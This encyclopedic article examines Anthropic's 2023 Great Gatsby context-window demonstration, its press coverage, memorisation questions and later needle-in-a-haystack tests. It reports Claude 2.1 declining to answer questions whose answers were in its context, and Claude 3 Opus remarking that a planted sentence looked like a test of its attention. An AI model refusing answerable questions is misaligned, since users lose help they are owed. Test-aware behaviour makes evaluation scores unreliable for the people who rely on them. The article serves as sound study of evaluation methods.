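# The Great Gatsby test of Claude's 100,000-token context window (May 2023)

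## What Anthropic showed in May 2023 and how it was received

The Gatsby test is a demonstration that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, published on 11 May 2023. The company's staff changed one line in the full text of *The Great Gatsby*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's 1925 novel, and gave the result to Claude Instant, the smaller, faster Claude model of that year. The narrator, Mr. Carraway, sells bonds in the novel, but the changed line made him "a software engineer that works on machine learning tooling at Anthropic." The staff asked the model to spot what was different, and it answered correctly in 22 seconds.

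Anthropic gave that account in two sentences of *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023), a short post announcing that Claude could now take in 100,000 tokens of text at once instead of 9,000. The novel gave readers a way to picture the new limit. At 72,000 tokens, it was eight times as long as the old limit allowed.

### Tokens, context windows and training

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. TechCrunch's report, which LBCI ran in Lebanon as *Anthropic's latest model can take 'The Great Gatsby' as input* (2023), gave the example of "fantastic", which becomes "fan", "tas" and "tic". Anthropic equated 100,000 tokens with about 75,000 English words. Different models split text differently, so two companies can get somewhat different token counts for the same book.

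The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it has to hold the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the model's own response. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text a model is trained on.

Anthropic's tutorial *Parametric memory and context* uses the term "parametric memory" for the knowledge that training stores in a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A model can name the author of *The Great Gatsby* from this memory, but it can report what a private contract says only if someone pastes the contract into the prompt. Text in the prompt does not change the parameters, so the model cannot use a document from an earlier session unless the user supplies it again.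 The distinction is slightly less clear in the Gatsby test, because the model may have known such a famous novel from training.

In May 2023 a window of 100,000 tokens was unusually large. Engadget's *Anthropic says its Claude AI can now read a whole book* gave limits of 8,000 tokens for OpenAI's standard GPT-4, 32,000 for an extended GPT-4 and around 4,000 for the public ChatGPT. The extended GPT-4 could have held less than half of *The Great Gatsby*.

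### The same novel a few days earlier

MosaicML had put *The Great Gatsby* into a model earlier that month than Anthropic. The start-up, which sold tools for training models, had just released StoryWriter, a small open model adapted for fiction by further training on 65,000-token excerpts from books. The model's documentation, *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023), dates it to 5 May. The developers gave StoryWriter the whole novel, 67,873 tokens by their count, followed by the word "EPILOGUE", and had it continue the text.

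The epilogue they printed has the right mood and some of the right places. Its narrator learns from a newspaper headline that Gatsby is dead, takes the last train to West Egg and sorts through Gatsby's letters, which date from 1918 and 1919. Then he reads that somebody has seen Gatsby in New York. None of this fits the book, in which Carraway first meets Gatsby in 1922 and is one of those who find his body in the swimming pool, even though the model had the full text in its context window. MosaicML generated several epilogues, of which this was one, according to its launch post, *Introducing MPT-7B*, now on the website of its later owner, Databricks.

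The launch post also gives StoryWriter's time, about 20 seconds to read the novel, or roughly 3,400 tokens a second. Claude Instant read 72,000 tokens in 22 seconds, or about 3,300 a second. Anthropic compared this with a person, who it estimated would need five hours or more to read 100,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens an hour, *The Great Gatsby* takes 3.6 hours, so the model was nearly 600 times as fast. But StoryWriter, a small open model, had matched that pace the week before. Anthropic's version added a question with a definite answer, since identifying an altered line can be marked right or wrong in a way that writing an epilogue can't.

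### What Anthropic claimed, and what it left out

After the example of the novel, Anthropic turned to business documents. It wrote that customers could put several documents or a whole book into the prompt and ask questions that "require synthesis of knowledge across many parts of the text." It suggested using financial statements, legislation, legal documents and entire codebases. It also pointed to a demonstration by the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI, which had transcribed a long podcast into 58,000 words and used Claude to summarise it and answer questions about it. Anthropic added that, for complex questions, the large window was "likely to work substantially better than vector search based approaches."

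Vector search was a common way around a small context window. A program splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the program converts it too, finds the few passages whose vectors are closest to it, and puts only those into the prompt. This takes little computation and works well when one passage holds the answer and resembles the question. It works badly when the answer depends on passages scattered through the document, or when no passage resembles the question. No passage in *The Great Gatsby* resembles Anthropic's request to spot what was different, so a vector search would have had very little basis for choosing passages.

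The claim was therefore plausible, at least for some questions, but Anthropic offered no measurement to support it and said only that it was "likely" true. The Decoder's *Anthropic's ChatGPT competitor can now analyze hundreds of pages at once* noted that any advantage over vector databases remained to be seen. A long prompt also costs money each time it is sent. Synthedia's *Anthropic's LLM Claude Now Has a 75K Word Context Window*, a newsletter commentary from the following day, quoted about one cent per thousand prompt tokens for the more advanced Claude model. At that price, each new question about *The Great Gatsby* would cost around 72 cents. Synthedia concluded that a model paired with a searchable knowledge base would remain more practical for information people consult repeatedly. It also called 22 seconds a very long wait for a digital service, which usefully qualifies the comparison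 with a human reader.

The post gives few details of the experiment. Anthropic did not publish the prompt, so a reader cannot tell whether the staff named the novel or told the model that exactly one line had changed. The post also leaves out the line's position in the book, the exact text of the model's answer, and the number of attempts. If the staff tried other alterations or other novels and the model failed on them, the post does not mention it. These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the result. You would expect one success from a model that finds such a line almost every time, but it would not be very surprising from a model that finds it one time in three.

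### How the press told it

Most outlets repeated the result without comment. Engadget reported it accurately, as did SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT rival Anthropic's Claude can now read a novel* (2023), which also mentioned MosaicML and remarked that the novel was becoming a favourite testing ground. Unlike several other outlets, SiliconANGLE specified that the model was Claude Instant and not the larger Claude.

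Some retellings changed the test. Voicebot's *Anthropic Generative AI Claude Expands From 9K to 100K Tokens* said that Anthropic uploaded the original novel first and then the altered one. TechRadar's *Look out, ChatGPT* also said that the company had Claude read the book twice. Anthropic did not describe uploading two copies, and together they would come to 144,000 tokens, too many for a 100,000-token window. Uploading them in separate sessions would not have helped, because the first copy would no longer have been in the window when the second arrived. The mistake probably came from the word "different", which can suggest a comparison with a second copy.

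SlashGear's *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Process Entire Novels In Under A Minute* strayed further from the source, reporting that Anthropic gave Claude the novel followed by an incorrect line and that Claude found the correct one. That task is much easier than finding an unmarked change, because the prompt states what to look for. The Decoder made a smaller error, which made the task sound harder than it was, when it reported that the company asked Claude *if* anything had changed. According to Anthropic, its staff asked what was different, which implies that something was.

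Voicebot also predicted that the announcement probably would not start a rapid race to expand context windows, because customers were not yet asking for that much room and the expense might be prohibitive. That prediction has held up poorly, as Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* now lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, enough for nearly fourteen copies of the novel at the 2023 token count.

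### What users found

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with software developers, the announcement received 924 points and 389 comments, according to Plushcap's *Anthropic on HN* (2023). It scored higher than any other Anthropic story on that list in 2023, including Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion, which received 552 points.

People who got access soon ran their own checks, and one of these resembled the Gatsby test with a control added. In a Hacker News thread from around the time of the launch, a user described giving the larger Claude model more than 40,000 tokens of messy text from a scanned document and asking for one column of a table. The model extracted it without a mistake. The user then changed a character in the table to see whether the model was making the data up, and the output changed to match. Another participant put a whole database schema into the window,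 and the model still invented a value. When he used vector search to select only the most relevant fields, it did exactly what he wanted. These are single anecdotes on different tasks, but the second is a counterexample to the idea that more text in the prompt is always better. Another commenter, who did not mention the Gatsby test, complained that outsiders could not judge a product in closed beta from "cherry-picked" posts on Twitter.

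A more careful trial came out the day after the announcement. In *Testing Anthropic Claude's 100k-token window on SEC 10-K Filings*, Jerry Liu (2023) tried the larger Claude model on the annual reports that Uber files with American regulators. Liu wrote for LlamaIndex, which makes software for connecting models to outside data and so had some stake in the outcome. A single report contained about 160,000 tokens, too many for the window, so Liu had to split the text, query the parts and merge the answers. He was impressed by the model's ability to draw material together but found that it could miss details. With one of the two merging methods, it also returned its old answer alongside the improved version, though he wanted only the new one. Liu then loaded the reports for 2019 to 2022 and asked how Uber's risks had changed over the years. The answer contained nothing from the reports after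 2019. Liu partly blamed the merging method, so the failure cannot be attributed to the model alone. A question about one report took around 150 seconds and cost $1.50 to $2, and the question about all four took nine or ten minutes.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, was better able to check the answers because he used a book he had written himself. He pasted in the book, on entrepreneurship, for his newsletter One Useful Thing. It was 29,868 words long, or about 40,000 tokens at Anthropic's conversion rate. Claude summarised it well, and he found no invented facts. He then asked for examples of the book's metaphors, which are harder to find because no fixed wording marks them, and got a good list with one repeated. He thought the model was an adequate editor but not a deeply insightful one.

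The most telling error came in a quiz Mollick had the model write for students. One question asked which founders were most likely to succeed, with young founders, solo founders, teams of strangers and family members as the options. The answer key listed family members as correct. Mollick's book reports that family members did better than other kinds of founding team, and that older founders did better than younger ones, but it never compares families with solo or young founders. The model had combined findings from separate comparisons into one that Mollick had not made. When he pointed this out, it identified the problem and cited the relevant text. Anthropic had advertised this sort of synthesis, and only someone who knew the book well would be likely to catch the error.

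The Gatsby test came up again in August 2025, in a Hacker News discussion of how models' answers get worse as prompts grow longer. An engineer wrote that the example had seemed "incredible" in 2023 but now felt "pretty cherry-picked". He gave no new information about how Anthropic had run the test. His suspicion is unconfirmed, but it is reasonable because the company never said how many attempts it made.

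One person replied that this was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester plants a sentence in a long text and asks about it. This person wrote that models with million-token windows passed such tests perfectly if the question and the planted sentence were similar enough, but that the tests were a poor guide to real work, where a model may have to connect two unrelated facts and reason from them. Another person replied, "Depends on the change."

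## How a model could find the altered line

Anthropic's staff asked Claude Instant what was different, but the model had only the altered copy. A person would normally compare the two versions side by side. The model could not do that, because two copies would have come to 144,000 tokens, more than its window could hold. It needed some other way to tell which line was wrong.

Claude could have found the altered line in four ways. It could have compared the text with a copy memorised in training, picked out words that cannot belong to a novel from 1925, or noticed that the line contradicts the rest of the book, where Carraway sells bonds. The prompt may also have contained a hint. Several of these could have worked together, and the 22-second response time does not help to distinguish them, because a model has to process the whole prompt before it answers in every case.

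### A memorised copy

Memorisation here means that a model can reproduce or recognise text from its training without having it in the prompt. Language models learn by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. If a model has memorised a passage, it gives the original next word a high probability and an altered word almost none, so the change stands out. The model only needs to have learned the passage around the change, not the whole book, but it must still use that low probability to produce a correct answer.

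*The Great Gatsby* is a good candidate for memorisation because it has been out of copyright in the United States since 2021 and free copies are easy to find online. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 97.5% of the novel near-verbatim (46,972 of its 48,177 words) from a later Claude model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered 14.8% from xAI's Grok 3 and 9.4% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not a ranking, because the settings differed between models and Gemini did better on this novel in other runs. A low figure also doesn't prove that a model lacks the text, since the researchers may have failed to extract it.

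Models do not necessarily memorise famous books. Ahmed and colleagues recovered only 2% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and 0.1% of Joseph Heller's *Catch-22* from the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model dates from February 2025, almost two years after the Gatsby test, so these results cannot show what Claude Instant had memorised.

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, May 2023) tested OpenAI's models, not Claude, on 571 works of fiction. Each model had to fill in a character's name removed from a short passage that contained no other names. One of the researchers got none right without looking anything up, so a model that does well was almost certainly trained on the book. GPT-4 gave the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 70% of those from *Emma*, compared with 82% and 10% for the cheaper model behind ChatGPT. Across the novels published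 before 1923, the averages were 24.4% for GPT-4 and 7.2% for the cheaper model.

If Anthropic's two models differed in a similar way, Claude Instant would have memorized much less of *The Great Gatsby* than the larger Claude. This is a guess by analogy, since neither study tested Claude Instant.

Chang and colleagues also found that the OpenAI models did better at other tasks, such as estimating when a book was first published, if they had memorised the book. Memory can therefore also help a model with the other ways of finding the altered line. For example, a model that recognises *The Great Gatsby* and knows its date can more easily spot a word from the wrong century.

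### Clues in the text and the prompt

The model hardly needed such help to find the altered line. The narrator says that he came East "in the spring of twenty-two", but "software" in its computing sense and "machine learning" both date from the 1950s, and Anthropic was two years old at the time of the test. Someone who had never opened the book could find the line by skimming until they reached the software engineer. The model had to take in a very long text, because the line could have been anywhere, but it did not have to connect one part of the text with another.

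Noticing that the line contradicts the rest of the novel is the more interesting route, because it could involve connecting separate passages. In the first chapter, Carraway goes East to "learn the bond business" and tells Tom Buchanan, "I'm a bond man." In the third, he hurries through lower New York to his job at the Probity Trust. In the fifth, Gatsby asks him whether he is selling bonds, and he replies that he is trying to. Whichever line the staff changed, several of these passages would still have contradicted it.

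Even so, the model may have needed only the nearby text to find the altered line. If the staff replaced "I'm a bond man", Tom's next line, "Who with?", would have been odd, because Carraway would just have told him who he worked for.

Anthropic's question implied that the text had been changed, so the model didn't have to decide whether it had. If the unpublished prompt also asked for something out of place, the task was easier still. The staff could have checked the effect of these hints by asking the same question about an unaltered copy, but Anthropic reported no such check. If the model had named a "difference" in the unaltered copy too, its success on the altered one would look less impressive.

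### The Harry Potter spells

The question of memory came up again in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a million-token context window. In a Hacker News thread titled *Claude Opus 4.6* (HellsMaddy, 2026), the user ck_one described giving the model the first four Harry Potter books, about 733,000 tokens, and asking for every spell. It listed 49 of the 50 on the user's reference list, missing only "Slugulus Eructo".

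Other users objected that fan websites list all these spells, and that the model had surely seen both the lists and the books in training. One user got the model to list 130 spells with no books attached and web search switched off. ck_one then tried the original question without the books, and the model missed about 15 of the 50 spells, so memory alone could account for roughly 35, and having the books in the prompt added about 14. But another participant pointed out that the text might have helped the model recall lists it had seen elsewhere, in which case it need not have found the added spells by reading.

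The model's one miss may be evidence that it worked from the books rather than reciting a fan list. A participant searched all seven books and could not find the name "Slugulus Eructo", which a model reciting a fan list might well have included.

Several people proposed fixing this by renaming the spells or adding a new one and seeing what the model listed. One of them expected the change to make the task easier, because models fixate on anything that stands out, such as a typo. That objection applies strongly to the Gatsby test too, since a software engineer stands out in a novel set in the 1920s.

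The marketing newsletter AI Fire, in *Stop Trusting AI With Your Data. It Doesn't Read, It PRETENDS* (2026), reports that somebody planted two invented spells, Fumbus and Driplo, and that every model missed both. This is weak evidence, because the newsletter attributes the experiment only to "researchers on Hacker News" and says they fed in all seven books. ck_one counted 1.75 million tokens in those books, far more than a million-token window holds, so the models may never have received the pages with the invented spells.

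### When the model has both versions

Including the original in the prompt is a cleaner way to study the problem, because the model doesn't have to remember it. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues did this in *AbsenceBench* (June 2025), a set of 4,302 tasks. They took poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and gave the model both versions. The model had to list exactly what was missing. The prompts averaged 5,000 tokens, about a fourteenth of the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

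The researchers tested 14 models on a task that a simple file-comparison program would have completed without error. They used the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed items and wrongly listed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6, both with extended reasoning switched on. Claude did well on numbers but badly on code.

Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on poems and code with lines added instead of deleted. On the poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning scored 99.5 for added lines and 73.5 for deleted ones. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.5 for added lines and 30.2 for deleted ones. The gap averaged 56.9 points across all three models and both kinds of text.

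The researchers' explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. For each token it processes, the model scores other tokens for relevance and takes information mainly from those that score highly. It can attend to the tokens of an added line, but a deleted line leaves none, so the model has to compare the two versions line by line and detect that one line has no counterpart. To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the other two models improved by even more points on some of the texts. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker showing where to look would help almost any reader.

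The comparison is also uneven because the added lines were about Harry Potter characters, and the prompt told the models so. A model could pick them out of a nineteenth-century poem without consulting the original. Finding an added line and finding a deleted one are logically the same task, since swapping the labels on the two versions turns one into the other. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects how conspicuous the additions were, and Anthropic's altered line was conspicuous in the same way.

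*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that models still detect additions better than omissions when the additions are less obvious. Models checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each flawed note had one medical fact removed, added or altered. The test measured how often a model scored the flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

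Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, since the model could search for specific facts instead of for whatever was missing. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

The AbsenceBench scores come from early 2025 models and don't show the limits of current ones. A model that can run code could also use a comparison program. AbsenceBench is relevant to the Gatsby test because it shows that the kind of edit matters a great deal. The staff changed a line by adding conspicuous new words, so the model didn't have to detect missing text.

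### Four edits to a novel

Suppose Anthropic had tried four edits to *The Great Gatsby*. The first is the line it actually used. The second has Carraway say, in a single place, that he sells insurance. The third changes one word in the first chapter, so that he buys a hundred volumes on banking and investment instead of a dozen. The fourth deletes the sentence about those volumes. Suppose it also made equivalent edits to an unpublished novel with a similar setting, in which the narrator also mentions his job several times. The table shows which routes a model could use to find each edit, apart from hints in the prompt.

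| Edit | Famous novel, memorised | Unpublished novel |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator becomes a software engineer | Memory, out-of-place words, contradiction | Out-of-place words, contradiction |
| The narrator sells insurance in one line | Memory, contradiction | Contradiction |
| A dozen volumes become a hundred | Memory | None |
| The sentence about the volumes disappears | Memory | None |

Anthropic's test belongs in the top left cell, where the model can find the altered line by any route, so success there is the least informative about which route it used. Success on the insurance edit in the unpublished novel is much more informative, because the model can find that edit only by connecting two statements about the narrator's job. If a model found the software engineer edit but missed the insurance salesman edit, it would probably have been relying on out-of-place words.

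The cells marked "None" are useful as controls. No person or model can tell that an unknown author originally wrote "a dozen" if "a hundred" makes equally good sense. If a model reliably named that word, the prompt must have contained a clue. In the famous novel, a model could find the same change from memory. It might also find the deletion, because the next sentence would appear where the model would have predicted the missing one. Fu and colleagues found that models generally did worse with fewer deletions and with longer poems, so finding one missing sentence in a whole novel would probably have been very hard for the models of that time.

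An obscure published novel might work nearly as well as an unpublished one. According to Slashdot's *Meta's Llama 3.1 Can Recall 42% of the First Harry Potter Book*, researchers found that the model had memorised 42% of the Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey. A text written after the model's training is safer still, and Anthropic used one in its September 2023 study of long prompts.

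### What one success proves

Anthropic reported only one run, which is poor evidence of how often the model would find the altered line. But the novel has thousands of sentences, so the model is very unlikely to have named the right one by luck, and the run is good evidence that it had some way of finding this line.

The model's success rate is its probability of finding the line in a single run. At the usual 95% confidence level, a statistician rejects a success rate if it would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. One success in one run therefore rules out only success rates below 5%, and the result is still compatible with a model that finds the line one time in ten.

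More runs would have quickly narrowed the range of plausible success rates. If the success rate is *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ, so the lowest rate not ruled out at the 5% level is the *n*th root of 0.05. Ten successes in ten runs would rule out rates below about 74%, and ruling out rates below 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic would have reported the run even if the model had failed. If the staff had been willing to try up to five times and publish any success, the result would rule out only rates below about 1%. There is no evidence that they did this, but the announcement doesn't rule it out. Even 59 successes with the same line wouldn't show whether the model could have found the insurance salesman.

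## From one altered line to repeated needle-in-a-haystack tests

Four months after the Gatsby test, Anthropic published *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), a study that avoided most of the test's weaknesses. Anthropic wanted to know which ways of writing a prompt helped the models most, so it measured how often Claude could answer questions about documents of roughly 70,000 and 95,000 tokens. The shorter documents were about as long as *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the work used Claude Instant 1.2, a later version of the model in the Gatsby test, but Anthropic also ran a few of the conditions on the larger Claude 2.

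### A document newer than the model

The staff chose a US government document dated 13 July 2023, after Claude's training data ended, so the model was unlikely to know its contents. They cut it into sections and had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each one, with one right answer and three wrong ones. For every question, they joined random sections until the text was long enough, placing the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end.

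Writing fair questions took some care. Claude tended to make the right answer more detailed than the wrong ones, which gave it away. It also wrote questions about "this notice", which nobody could answer once the text contained a dozen notices.

The staff ran two checks that the Gatsby test lacked. First, they gave Claude Instant only the passage behind each question, and it answered about 90% correctly. They discarded the questions it missed, because those errors could not be attributed to the length of the text. Second, they gave it a random section that did not contain the answer. Guessing among four options should succeed 25% of the time, but Claude Instant got 34% right, probably from general knowledge or from clues in the wording.

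Claude Instant did better in every comparison when prompted to copy out relevant quotations before answering. Examples of correctly answered questions about other parts of the document also helped, and five helped more than two. Examples from general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water, did not help. Claude 2's score rose from 93.9% to 96.1% with the method that had worked best for Claude Instant, which cut its errors by 36%. These scores include some lucky guesses. If Claude 2's guesses were right as often as Claude Instant's, it answered about 91% of the questions correctly without guessing before the improvement and 94% after.

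Claude Instant also did worse the further the passage was from the question at the end of the prompt, while Claude 2 did only slightly worse when the passage was in the middle of the longer documents. So an altered line in the first chapter of *The Great Gatsby* might have been harder for Claude Instant to find than one in the last.

Liu, Lin and colleagues had found a different pattern that July in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). The models they tested answered questions from a set of documents or looked up a value in a long list, and often did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input. Anthropic suggested that length might explain the difference, since the paper's examples averaged about 15,000 tokens.

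### Kamradt's grid

Other researchers adopted a simpler test by the developer Greg Kamradt, who published his code as *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023). The work of Liu, Lin and colleagues inspired him, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*.

Kamradt's haystack was a collection of Paul Graham's essays, cut to the desired length. The needle was a sentence he inserted saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He asked the model what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco was, and GPT-4 graded the reply. He then repeated this at other lengths and depths, where a depth of 0% is the top of the text and 100% is the bottom. The grades form a grid that shows where a model fails.

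On 8 November 2023 he ran the test on GPT-4 Turbo, a new OpenAI model with a window of 128,000 tokens. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show 15 lengths and 15 depths, or 225 combinations, with extra runs at the longer lengths. GPT-4 Turbo always found the needle at the very top of the text. Its recall began to fall above 73,000 tokens when the needle was between 7% and 50% of the way down. *The Great Gatsby* is about 73,000 tokens long, so the model might miss a sentence in the novel even though its window could hold nearly twice as much text.

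Claude 2.1 came out on 21 November with a window of 200,000 tokens, and Kamradt tested it the same day. This time he used 35 lengths and 35 depths, for 1,225 combinations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported that the model was almost always right when the needle was at the very beginning or end. At other depths, its performance began to slip at about 24,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 90,000. Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test* gives the model's overall score as 27%.

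That result was awkward for Anthropic. Its *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* acknowledged that earlier models with long context windows had sometimes missed information in the middle of a text, and presented the new model as an improvement in this respect.

One rerun of the GPT-4 Turbo test did not reproduce the model's failures. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum described repeating the test on the part of the grid where the model had looked weakest, with seven lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens and seven depths from 20% to 80%. The model found the needle all 49 times. It also found a different needle, about Amazon's revenue, every time. If the 49 runs were independent, they would rule out success rates below about 94% for the first needle in that part of the grid.

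The user suspected that the earlier tests had gone wrong because they were run through an intermediary software library, but never reproduced the failures to confirm this. Whatever the cause, two people got very different results from the same model with the same sentence in the same essays. Every cell in a chart of hundreds depends on the same choices about the prompt and the software, so the chart can be less reliable than it looks.

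### Why Claude 2.1 held back

Anthropic replied in December that Claude 2.1 had often been unwilling to answer, which is different from failing to find the needle. In passages quoted by flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*, the model typically replied that the essay gave no definitive answer about the most fun thing to do in San Francisco. Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 to make fewer unsupported claims, and believed this also made it reluctant to rely on a sentence unrelated to the surrounding text. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes another case, in which Anthropic's staff put a sentence declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text. Claude 2.1 would not recognise the holiday when a user asked about it.

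Anthropic added a single line to the start of Claude's reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" (Willison, 2023, *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*), and the score rose from 27% to 98%. A language model continues the text so far, so after this opening it is much more likely to quote a sentence than to apologise for not having an answer.

This is strong evidence that most of the failures were not retrieval failures, since the added line doesn't indicate where the needle is. But reluctance alone doesn't explain why Claude 2.1 answered so reliably when the needle was at the very top or bottom, where it was just as irrelevant to the essays. The Decoder also reported that the line improved answers about sentences that belonged in the documents, so out-of-place needles were not the only problem.

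flyingpenguin, a security blog, objected that Anthropic had moved the goalposts. The needle named the *best* thing to do and the question asked for the *most fun*, which isn't the same, so the model had some reason to hesitate. This is a fair criticism of the question, though most people would accept the sandwich as an answer. A more serious worry is that a model whose reply already begins with "the most relevant sentence" has little chance to say that the answer is missing. To find out whether the remedy has that cost, a tester would also have to use haystacks with no needle in them.

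Claude Instant passed the Gatsby test by pointing out a line that didn't belong, whereas Claude 2.1 lost marks in Kamradt's test when it treated an odd sentence as a poor basis for an answer. Nils Durner had already suggested in *Claude 2.1*, a blog post about the release, that ignoring irrelevant noise might be a useful feature. Someone asking about a contract may well prefer a model that distrusts an unrelated sentence, provided it mentions that the sentence is there.

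### The pizza needle

A later model, Claude 3 Opus, did mention it. Anthropic released Opus, then its most capable model, in March 2024 and tested it on a broader version of Kamradt's test. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, staff drew each needle and its question from a set of 30, added a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents, and ran 20 variations for each combination of length and depth. Every prompt ended with a version of the line that had improved Claude 2.1's results.

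In one test, the needle was a sentence naming figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious pizza topping, according to the "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". Claude 3 Opus quoted the sentence, as the prompt required. It added that the sentence seemed out of place among documents about programming languages and start-ups, and that someone might have "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

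Unlike in the Gatsby test, the model pointed out what was different without being asked. Anthropic printed only one reply of this kind and wrote that such replies occurred "in certain instances", so it isn't clear how common they were.

Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, posted the reply on X, and some readers took it as a sign of self-awareness. VentureBeat's more ordinary explanation was that the model's training data could have included descriptions of needle-in-a-haystack tests. The public web data in its training ended in August 2023, three months before Kamradt ran his test, so that data couldn't have described his. The training data could have described older tests that hide a sentence in a text. But the model didn't need training on any such test to recognize that a sentence about pizza didn't belong in an essay on start-ups.

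Albert concluded that the industry needed to "move past artificial tests to more realistic evaluations". If a model can tell that a sentence was planted, its score may not predict how it will treat an important clause that resembles the surrounding text.

### The two designs side by side

| | Gatsby test | Kamradt's test of Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is different? | What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco? |
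| Haystack | One famous novel | Paul Graham's essays |
| Change to the text | One altered line that contradicts the story | One added sentence on an unrelated subject |
| Length | 72,000 tokens | 35 lengths, from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens |
| Depth | Not reported | 35 depths, from top to bottom |
| Reported trials | 1 | 1,225 combinations of length and depth |

The two tests differ most in their questions. Kamradt asked about San Francisco, so the model could search for that and ignore everything else. Anthropic's staff named no subject, so the model had to notice the altered line unprompted. A model that could find any fact on request but never noticed anything strange would do well on Kamradt's test and fail the Gatsby test. Claude 2.1 had nearly the opposite problem, probably losing most of its marks on Kamradt's test because it recognized that the inserted sentence didn't belong.

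A model's familiarity with the text also matters less in Kamradt's design. Graham's essays are free online and a model may well have memorised some of them, but they don't contain the answer. When the user on OpenAI's forum left the needle out and asked the question anyway, GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't find the information. In the Gatsby test, remembering the original novel could have been enough to identify the altered line.

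The larger number of trials is a clear improvement, though a smaller one than the table suggests, because all 1,225 combinations used the same sentence and question. They can show how results change with length and depth, but they provide little more evidence than a single trial about which sentences a model can find. Anthropic's 30 needles addressed that problem better than a finer grid would have.

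### Scores near the ceiling

Claude 3 Opus found the needle 99.4% of the time on average, and 98.3% of the time at 200,000 tokens. Claude 2.1 scored 94.5% and 92.7% on the same version of the test. At 200,000 tokens, Claude 2.1 slightly outscored the two newer, smaller Claude 3 models, Sonnet (91.4%) and Haiku (91.9%).

Changes to the test explain some of the rise in scores since Kamradt's first charts. *LongAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to handle long inputs, kept his needle and essays but asked for the *best* thing to do, matching the needle's wording, and added Anthropic's line about the most relevant sentence. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), a paper on a new model design, gave the model more help. Its prompt said that the document contained important hidden information and supplied the first words of the answer, "The best thing to do in San Francisco is". The model only had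 to find the same words in the text and copy what came next, so scores from these versions are not comparable with Kamradt's original figures.

In July 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a vector database, wrote that models typically did well on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which had led people to think long inputs were largely a solved problem. Chroma disagreed because the test measures only a narrow kind of retrieval.

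The following month the newsletter Every ran a test that looks more like Anthropic's demonstration than Kamradt's grid. Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) reviewed a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a million-token window. The staff hid two film scenes in 900,000 words of Sherlock Holmes, at 43% and 68% depth. In the first, from *A Real Pain* (2024), two cousins deal with grief at JFK Airport. In the second, from *You've Got Mail* (1998), Tom Hanks takes all the caviar at a party in Manhattan. The staff asked Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find and analyse the scenes.

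All three models found both scenes. An American airport stands out in a Victorian detective story about as much as a machine learning engineer does in *The Great Gatsby*, and a whole scene is easier to find than one line. Claude took 41.8 seconds, compared with 69.2 for Flash and 78.0 for Pro. Claude therefore processed about 24,000 tokens a second, seven times the pace of Claude Instant in 2023.

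The models differed mainly in what they did after finding the scenes. Both Gemini models sometimes gave *A Real Pain* the wrong title, and in one run Flash called it *Lady Bird*. Claude gave no title. Its answers were about 500 words long, while Pro wrote 1,591 words and Flash 3,372. Every preferred the Gemini models for detailed analysis.

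## Why finding one sentence does not show understanding of a long text

A model has to find a passage before it can reason about it, and most questions about a long text require both. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, one sentence contains the whole answer and the model only has to report it. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still be bad at combining passages, comparing them, or tracking how things change between them.

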